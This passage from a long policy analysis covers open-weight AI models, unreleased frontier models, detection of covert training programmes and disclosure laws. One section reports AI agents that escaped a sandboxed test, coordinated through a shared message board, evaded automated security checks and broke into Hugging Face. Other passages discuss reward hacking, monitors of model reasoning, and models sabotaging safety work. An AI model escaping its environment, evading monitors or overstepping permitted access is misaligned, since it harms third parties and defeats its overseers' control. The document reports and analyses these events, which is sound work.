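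Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to the export controls. If that is true, Kimi K3 is weak evidence of what a developer can achieve without them.

Chips also limit the use of a finished model. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, though anyone can rent it. The Japanese institute estimated that running the model on all 41 ExploitBench flaws cost $679 and took about 74 hours. A criminal group could easily manage that, but it would be a serious obstacle for a casual attacker such as a teenager.

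Withholding a model probably makes others take longer to match it, because they cannot distil a model they cannot query. CAISI and AISI tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and The Decoder notes that the abilities they found are almost impossible to reach through the public versions. A follower that relies on copying would have to wait or learn to train those abilities itself. Withholding does less to slow a company that trains its model on practice tasks, as Z.ai says it did. The "built anyway" argument depends on followers needing nothing from the leader, which may be true of Z.ai's work on hacking but not of Moonshot's work in general.

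### What the lag can reveal about secret builders

The figures in the table compare only models that testers could access, so they leave out any model that a government or company never released and never showed to AISI or CAISI. The lag therefore can't establish whether a secret model exists or how good it is.

Z.ai's result gives some idea of who could build a comparable model. CAISI's assessment puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is small for a company competing at the frontier, although investors valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026. If Z.ai could roughly match Mythos Preview on attack-building tests in less than five months, a large state that wanted to do the same probably could too. That supports the first premise of the "built anyway" argument, at least for states and for attack-building skills.

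However, Z.ai had been publishing language models since 2021, and a new secret programme would not have that experience. The programme could save a good deal of time by downloading GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 and training it further in private. It would then be relying on what others had published, so restraint by open-weight developers would slow it down.

Release dates are also a poor guide to when anyone first has a capability. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about six months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally in February. Z.ai had the model before outsiders could download it, so its own lag was shorter, and so would have been the lag of any government with access to its unreleased models.

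The lag also describes only the fastest open-weight developer. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow, perhaps by years, for people who can't train a model. A state that can train its own models would lose only the help it gets from published weights.

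## What is already built and used out of public view?

The diffusion lag leaves out many models from well-known companies, which use their newest models privately before selling them and never sell some of them. Companies have published a fair amount about this internal use and the versions they supply to vetted customers. Much less is public about military use, and beliefs about covert state programmes rest mostly on inference.

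### Inside the companies

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, which now looks like a long time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) finds that the wait between first internal use and release has since become shorter. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI's staff may have started using it earlier. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. A shorter wait doesn't mean companies hide less, since a company that has just released one model may already be using a better one.

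AI developers use models internally for some of their most sensitive work, including AI research, producing training data and testing other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average.

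A model doing this work often has access that no customer would give it, for example to training systems, security controls and model weights. Delaney and colleagues worry that it might sabotage safety research or corrupt the data used to train its successor, and that an employee might steal the weights or use the model in an attack. Some employees can use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters and are often unavailable to customers. Anthropic used one in a trial that measured how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols.

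Apollo Research, the safety organisation that published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, was most concerned that a company might lose control of a model it was using to develop other models, or that a small group might use private models to gain power without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely either is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts internal systems among the main gaps in public evidence about how companies develop AI, though it accepts that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

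Companies may become more secretive as their models get better at AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. One suggested that a company might train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, partly to stop rivals from copying the original. Others thought that leaks, the need for revenue and a culture of boasting would work against secrecy. For example, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, although it had not released the model.

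### The models that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 outsiders learned an unusual amount about a private OpenAI model, because copies of it broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work well with other agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves). In a report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI said that it never intended the model for public use and that only a few staff used it.

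OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, played a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the source for most of the dates below, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is the source for the June alert.

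| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store, which becomes a message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team, by the end of the month |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
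| 4–8 July | The agents overload the store; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face login credentials and break in | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
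| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was among the victims. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. By then, nine days had passed since OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and eight weeks since they first reached the internet.

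The managers handling the July outage did not know that a team had seen the agents online in May. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests. OpenAI now says it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

The test was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that could not solve a task looked for the answer elsewhere. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their environment when the proper tools failed.

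The agents also had fewer guardrails than the models OpenAI sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors* had called this possibility speculative, but it is now confirmed for at least one company. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems in this test by a factor of more than 100. The company already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

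### What outsiders found out, and when

Details came out over about five weeks. In late July OpenAI confirmed that the agents had broken into four accounts on four services, but did not name the services. Fortune (2026) reported that another affected company, Modal Labs, had identified itself. OpenAI presented a timeline at a security conference on 5 August and published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, released their own investigation the same day. They found that the agents had evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid humans.

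In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) argued in early August that the public also needed the exact instructions given to the models, since an agent told to hack is different from one told not to. OpenAI's later report partly addressed this with extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages. Outsiders still can't test the model that did most of the damage because, according to Fortune, OpenAI has deactivated it.

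Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk that Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute all had similar incidents within about a year. In Meta's case, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, a model under development got into an outside system after a testing company set up its environment wrongly. Saxe blames a culture in which exhausted teams race to release models and treat security as a university computer lab might. He was speaking from his time at Meta and did not claim to know what happened inside OpenAI.

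Lambert thinks companies have probably missed or not reported other incidents. The Hugging Face case gives some reason to agree. Hugging Face noticed the agents' attack and said so publicly, but the agents also read 956 stored passwords and other secrets on OpenAI's own computers. If they had stayed on those computers, only OpenAI could have reported the incident.

### The Astra pause

During that investigation, OpenAI found another reason to slow down. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, the unreleased model that became GPT-6 Astra, and it told the public the next day. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new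 kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The pause that followed, as press reports often called it, was partial. OpenAI stopped the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training and testing. Separately, it had suspended some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back one large training run until 28 August.

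OpenAI told the US government voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It dropped the promise in February, applying the "built anyway" argument to development instead of release. It reasoned that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

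On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks. OpenAI worried that the browser flaws in the test had been in Astra's training data, so it made a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI still judged its new safeguards good enough for a release, with the most advanced hacking functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

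The delay seems to have been useful. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and had trained Astra to respect such limits, so the result is weaker evidence about misbehaviour nobody has seen yet. OpenAI promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing, but the company itself decided when to end the pause.

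### Versions for vetted users

The best-documented private models are those that companies supply to approved customers with some guardrails lifted. About 150 organisations received Mythos Preview, according to TechSpot, and by June its users had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. US export controls led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, and some of these organisations regained access first. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported the government's consent on 27 June, four days before Fable 5 returned for everyone else.

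Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. The company says its generally available models block most hacking-related work, so these programmes are the main route for professionals who need to do such work. In late November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026)).

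OpenAI has a similar system. CyberScoop describes three levels from spring 2026: ordinary GPT-5.5, a version with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists hired to attack their clients' systems. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the most permissive version went first to people responsible for securing critical infrastructure. Approval depends on the applicant's identity, purpose and ability to strengthen security more widely. According to OpenAI, approved users can then reduce refusals with a switch in the Codex app.

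Being "unrestricted" is thus often a setting on a user's account. The companies publish the rules for getting this access and can revoke it, which they can't do with an altered open-weight model. But they choose the users, and outsiders have no full list of who is approved or what those users do with the models. A small foreign hospital may find it harder to qualify than an American agency. The "only outlaws" argument has some force here, because an unvetted defender must use either a model that blocks most security work or an open-weight one. Hugging Face used an open-weight model for this reason when it investigated OpenAI's attack.

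### The dispute with the Pentagon

A government can also want fewer limits than a developer is willing to allow. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of Claude. Interconnects recorded *Dean Ball on open models and government control* as news of the designation broke. Ball, who writes on AI policy, understood the government to be threatening to bar military contractors from any business with Anthropic, which would stop Nvidia from selling it chips and Amazon from selling it computing. He said the government had no power to go that far, and both he and his interviewer, Lambert, opposed the designation.

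The public heard about this disagreement because the company refused a military request. If another developer accepted every request, neither side would have much reason to publicise the terms, so a lack of disputes elsewhere doesn't show that other models come with limits. This dispute was also about what the military may do with a model, so it reveals little about what the military is already doing.

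Ball thinks the affair strengthens the case for open weights in the long run. Officials in other countries had already told him they feared that an American president might switch off public services that run on American closed models. Anyone who holds the weights is safe from that. He calls open models an "insurance policy" against government control of AI. But Lambert mentioned the opposite worry, that the Pentagon can use an open-weight model for any purpose because no developer can refuse.

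Ball also expected open models to fall further behind over the next five years, because American companies have much more computing power. The lags that AISI and CAISI measured later in 2026 don't show this happening yet, at least for hacking.

### Covert state programmes

States certainly run secret hacking programmes. Saxe's examples include Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack that disabled Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and other American companies. He also describes a network of small contractors that find software flaws for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the military. These examples are evidence that states would have a use for a model like Mythos, but not that any state has secretly built one.

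The case that states are doing so, or soon will, is an inference from motive and means. The motive is strong, because a model that finds flaws could replace some of what states now pay contractors for. As for the means, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on a fairly small budget and then published it. Saxe, a former NSA contractor, told ChinaTalk that if he worked at the agency he would want to train GLM-5.3 further for its own operations, and that national militaries will "probably" do this eventually. This is an informed guess, and he did not say he knew of such a project.

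Saxe doubts that the best hacking agencies would gain most, because they already have skilled people, a few dozen of whom can run a large operation. Second- or third-tier agencies may benefit more, since they could use a model in place of staff who take a decade to train. If he is right, the most likely covert programme is a modest one that starts from a downloaded model, rather than the secret frontier laboratory people often imagine when they say a state will build such models anyway.

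A lack of public evidence is little reassurance. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons network, stayed hidden for years despite its size, and a team retraining an open-weight model could be tiny by comparison. Saxe also knows of no US government body that brings together signs of how adversaries are using AI.

### Normal practice, but how well known?

The best model in existence is usually one that the public can't use, so in one sense private development is already normal at the frontier. Mythos Preview, Astra and OpenAI's research model are examples from a single year, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The "built anyway" argument is right that developers build very capable models in private, but these developers are a few companies that keep tight control of their weights,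 so their having a model is a poor reason for somebody else to publish an equivalent.

Much of this development is known, at least in outline. OpenAI disclosed its concern about Astra within a day, and both companies advertise their programmes for vetted users. Officials can also compel known companies to answer questions, which they could not do with a laboratory whose existence was secret. The Next Web reports that after the Hugging Face attack, 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena.

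The second reading is more convincing for companies than for states, but nearly all the examples are things that a company chose to reveal, and nobody can count what companies have kept secret. OpenAI's research model is the main exception, and outsiders learned of it late. A regulator who had known in May that agents were escaping onto the internet could have asked OpenAI to stop the tests. By 21 July there were no tests left to stop, and officials could only ask for the records. Europe's duty to report serious incidents might not have helped, because it may not cover a model that its developer never put on the market.

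## Could a secret AI programme be detected?

Officials can question OpenAI about an unreleased model, but they would have to find a covert programme before they could ask about it. Large programmes are easier to find than small ones because they need many chips and the buildings, electricity, cooling and staff to run them.

### How big a training run is

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. If a run takes *C* operations and lasts *t* seconds, and each chip completes *r* useful operations a second, the run needs

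C ÷ (r × t)

chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, completes about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or 40% of its rated speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip therefore gets through about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^27 operations needs about 290,000 chips. Each uses about 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling, so together they draw about 400 MW.

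| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Average American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW | 330,000 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW | 33,000 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | 3,300 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 40 kW | 33 |

A developer willing to wait can use fewer chips. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW could finish a run of 10^27 operations in two years, though this assumes that each chip does about twice as much useful work as in the table. A much longer run would be pointless, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would finish first.

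### Counting the chips

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A secret chip factory is therefore unrealistic for now, and a covert programme has to get its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

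Those purchases leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and over three times the number needed for the largest run in the table. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is or what it is being used for.

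Smuggling makes the count less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Even 290,000 H100s would be enough for a training run of 10^27 operations in 100 days. But the chips probably went to many buyers, and most buyers had no reason to hide them from the Chinese government.

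### Buildings, cooling and electricity

Few buildings use as much power as a data centre with 290,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska site with the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s. The site cost an estimated $9 billion and draws 237 MW before cooling. At the same price per chip, a 290,000-chip site would cost about $13 billion. Excluding data centres and cryptocurrency mines, Parshall finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that draw at least 150 MW, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

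Epoch's researchers estimated the Omaha site's size from satellite images, regulatory filings and the cooling equipment. Cooling indicates power use because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes another clue, the public permits that gas turbines need. xAI installed such turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis. Epoch's estimates based on cooling can be wrong by a factor of two, but that matters little when checking whether a 400 MW site exists.

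Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which a computer program looked for data centres in satellite images. It found every one that used more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They assume at first that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they think hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

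Investigators who can get electricity records can detect much smaller sites. Parshall studied installations of 16 H100s, which would draw about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night, while a training site runs around the clock. Among 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had demand that steady, few enough for inspectors to visit.

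Utilities already do something similar. Around the early 2010s, about 4,000 cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity, and Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kW. The provincial utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

Some small sites would still not stand out in the records. For those, Parshall estimates how many premises inspectors would have to visit for a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert network. In many scenarios, the number is comparable to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections that the American agency OSHA carries out each year. Inspections on that scale would be expensive but feasible for a government.

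These methods work for a government looking for a private group in its own country. If the government itself runs the secret programme, it controls the electricity records and can refuse inspectors. A foreign rival would have to rely on satellites, intercepted communications and spies, and the detection limit is publicly known only for satellites.

### People who know

A large programme also needs engineers, and few people have trained a frontier model. If several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, colleagues might notice, as Flyorov noticed the missing papers on uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Two would monitor where AI researchers work, and five would protect whistleblowers.

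MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network of small training sites would be especially exposed to informers. The network might need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and its operators could not be sure that every technician would keep the secret. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of more powerful AI, wants a treaty to reward and protect researchers who report illegal work.

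Suppose each person who knows about a programme has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it that year is 0.99^n, where *n* is the number of people who know. That is 82% for a team of 20 but less than 1% for a staff of 500. People in a frightened or loyal workforce may not decide independently. The Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff, so the number who know may matter less than whether they understand what they are working on and have somewhere safe to report it.

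### Which programmes could stay hidden

A private company could not realistically hide a training run of 10^27 operations from its own government, because the chips alone would cost billions and the site would be visible from space. A large state would also have difficulty hiding the building from its rivals, but it might not need to, because it could train the model in a data centre they already know about. China and the United States each have many data centres, and satellite images do not show which model the chips inside are training.

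A state could also spread the work over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts for this in secret, though not easily. It estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW, many of which could take part in such a run. The amount of computation chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, the 400 MW run will need only about 100 MW in three years, so a fixed power limit will gradually miss more of the programmes it was meant to catch.

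A training run of 10^25 operations needs about 4 MW, which is below what the satellite test detected. A state could hide one fairly easily, and a well-funded private group might manage it in a country that doesn't check electricity use. The resulting model would be much weaker than a frontier one, though how much weaker depends on training methods, which improve every year.

Further training of a published model is the hardest case to detect. The expensive pretraining is already done and the result is free to download, and GLM-5.3's hacking gains came entirely from the later stage. MIRI's draft treaty would ban later-stage training runs above 10^23 operations on more capable models. A run of that size would need 29 chips and 40 kW (see table). A frontier company may use far more computation for post-training, but even a hundred times as much would need only about 4 MW. The team could be small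 and would not need an unusual building. Cloud companies could check who rents their chips, but an order to train a hacking model would look much like an order to train a model for hospitals.

Published weights therefore weaken oversight as well as guardrails. Without a strong open-weight model, a small covert programme would have to start with a pretraining run that somebody might notice.

### Proposals for verification

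Most plans for detecting secret AI programmes assume that governments have already agreed on a limit. Governments then have to check what known data centres are doing, keep new chips from going anywhere else, and find any chips that a party failed to declare.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential plan. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, which an inspector could later use to check that a declared run had produced those weights. Officials would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock. The plan does not cover home computers, and it aims to keep the developer's data and model confidential.

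The snapshots only work on chips that someone has declared and modified, so later proposals add ways to check the same thing from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) relies on the fact that training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, which makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In earlier work, sensors clamped to a chip's power cables distinguished training from other uses with 97% accuracy. An inspector is more likely to have access only to the whole building's meter, where the rhythm is harder to detect and some unrelated equipment produces a similar one. An operator could also disguise the rhythm, so the paper focuses on whether this would be cheap enough to be worthwhile.

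Several studies in 2025 combined such methods so that one could make up for another's weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) combines satellites, inspections of chip factories, monitoring of electricity use and protected whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because outsiders may not be able to reliably find every secret site.

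Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first part of such a system to fail as the limit falls, because smaller clusters are much harder to find. Inspectors can monitor declared chips one at a time, and the few chip factories will stay easy to watch for some years. But if the search fails, inspectors will see only the computing that governments choose to declare.

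Researchers have mostly estimated how large a covert site could be, and rarely how long it would stay hidden. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, considered a Chinese programme that starts diverting chips a year before a treaty. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that, even if the United States did its part well, the programme could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation.

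That range would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The upper figure is nearly enough for a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days. The estimate covers only obtaining the chips, and American agencies might still find them once the programme was using them. Parshall instead says inspectors should find a site within two years, because covert computing loses much of its value after that.

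No government has yet agreed to any of this. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown in automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

### What companies must disclose about unreleased models

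Laws can provide information about known companies that satellites can't. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the main duties are to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report serious safety incidents.

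A company that never releases a model never has to post the public report, but it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, these summaries are normally due every three months, and the state will publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that a company's published framework must also explain how it secures unreleased weights and governs internal use. Anyone can therefore read the company's policy without learning which models it applies to.

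New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to make it more like California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that companies' frameworks will have to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. If that rule had been in force and the escape of OpenAI's agents had counted as an incident, New York officials might have heard about it in the spring, seven weeks before the public did. Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

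California's threshold of 10^26 operations corresponds to about 29,000 chips and 40 MW in the table. A developer that size is already visible in satellite images, so the law mostly adds detail about companies that outsiders could find anyway. A small team that retrains a published model is unlikely to have the $500 million in revenue required for the stricter duties to apply.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, so the Commission could hear about a model while it is still in training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that European developers' disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California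 makes companies publish theirs.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, assess risks throughout a model's life, and send the Commission's AI Office a report by the time they put the model on the market. But the Act largely exempts research and development before that point, so a company that kept a model for its own research could argue that most of these duties never applied.

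The United States appears to have no federal law that requires developers to disclose unreleased models. OpenAI voluntarily told the government about Astra's hacking ability. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws but would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress overrode California's law without replacing its rules on internal use, American regulators would know less about unreleased models than they do now.

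### Whistleblowers and military programmes

An employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator that a company's summary is incomplete. SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities if their job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The law doesn't protect contractors or most other staff, including an engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work. The EU protects a wider group, because its general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act and includes contractors. In May 2025, US senators proposed a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers.

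These protections do little for someone working on a military programme. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American state can't inspect a classified federal programme. People on such a programme can report concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but telling a journalist may be a crime. If officials and legislators with clearance decide that a secret model is acceptable, nobody else in the country has a lawful way to learn about it.

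## Do released weights help attackers more than defenders?

Anyone can download published weights, so a release strengthens both attackers and defenders. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American technology companies argued publicly about which side gains more. At the time, the press was reporting that some US officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models.

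### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, 25 companies, investors and non-profit groups argued for openness in a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. Much of the letter is about economic benefits, such as lower prices and not depending on one supplier. On security, the signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models of similar ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, because attackers already use advanced AI.

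Supporters of open weights also compare them with open-source software, whose code anyone can check for mistakes. The comparison works fairly well for flaws in other people's software, because more of it will get checked if more teams have a strong model. It works less well for flaws in the model itself. Programmers can usually point to the faulty line of code, but researchers can't yet identify a model's dangerous abilities by inspecting its weights. And although most software users want the corrected version, somebody who wants to misuse a model will keep the uncorrected copy.

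The signatories' last security argument is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Both had happened that summer. In June, Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 user to comply with an export order, and three days before the letter, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In OpenAI's case, though, outsiders mainly lacked information about the company's tests, which it could have shared without publishing any weights.

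Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a "public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

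He disagreed with the signatories about who benefits from wide access to dangerous abilities, and thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more. Biology worried him most, because a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even if everything went well.

Amodei's main fear, however, was that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States in AI. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. He concluded that rules about published weights would not affect such a model. People who say that capable models will be built anyway often go further and conclude from the same possibility that withholding weights is pointless. Amodei's own proposals focus on chips, distillation and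 safety testing.

Neither side wants a ban, and both accept that nobody can recall published weights. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test for danger before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is risky because the model that caused it will stay in circulation, but a test is useful only if it predicts what people will do with the model.

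### What each side sells

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, so it gains when more organisations run their own models. Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI and Black Forest Labs have published weights. Perplexity and Replit build products on other companies' models, and those models get cheaper when more developers compete. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers and would have customers whether released weights helped attackers or defenders more.

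Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Chinese open-weight models compete with it at much lower prices. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his aim. The restrictions he supports on chips and distillation would still hold back some of the same competitors. Lawfare repeats an Axios report in which a source close to the Trump administration claimed that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source is anonymous and doesn't single out Anthropic, so the claim is weak evidence against Amodei's account.

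Both sides would profit if their argument won, so it makes sense to look for evidence from people with less at stake. But much of the evidence on attacks comes from companies that sell security.

### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess marginal risk, the added harm that OpenAI considered before publishing gpt-oss. Their method has six steps:

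1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
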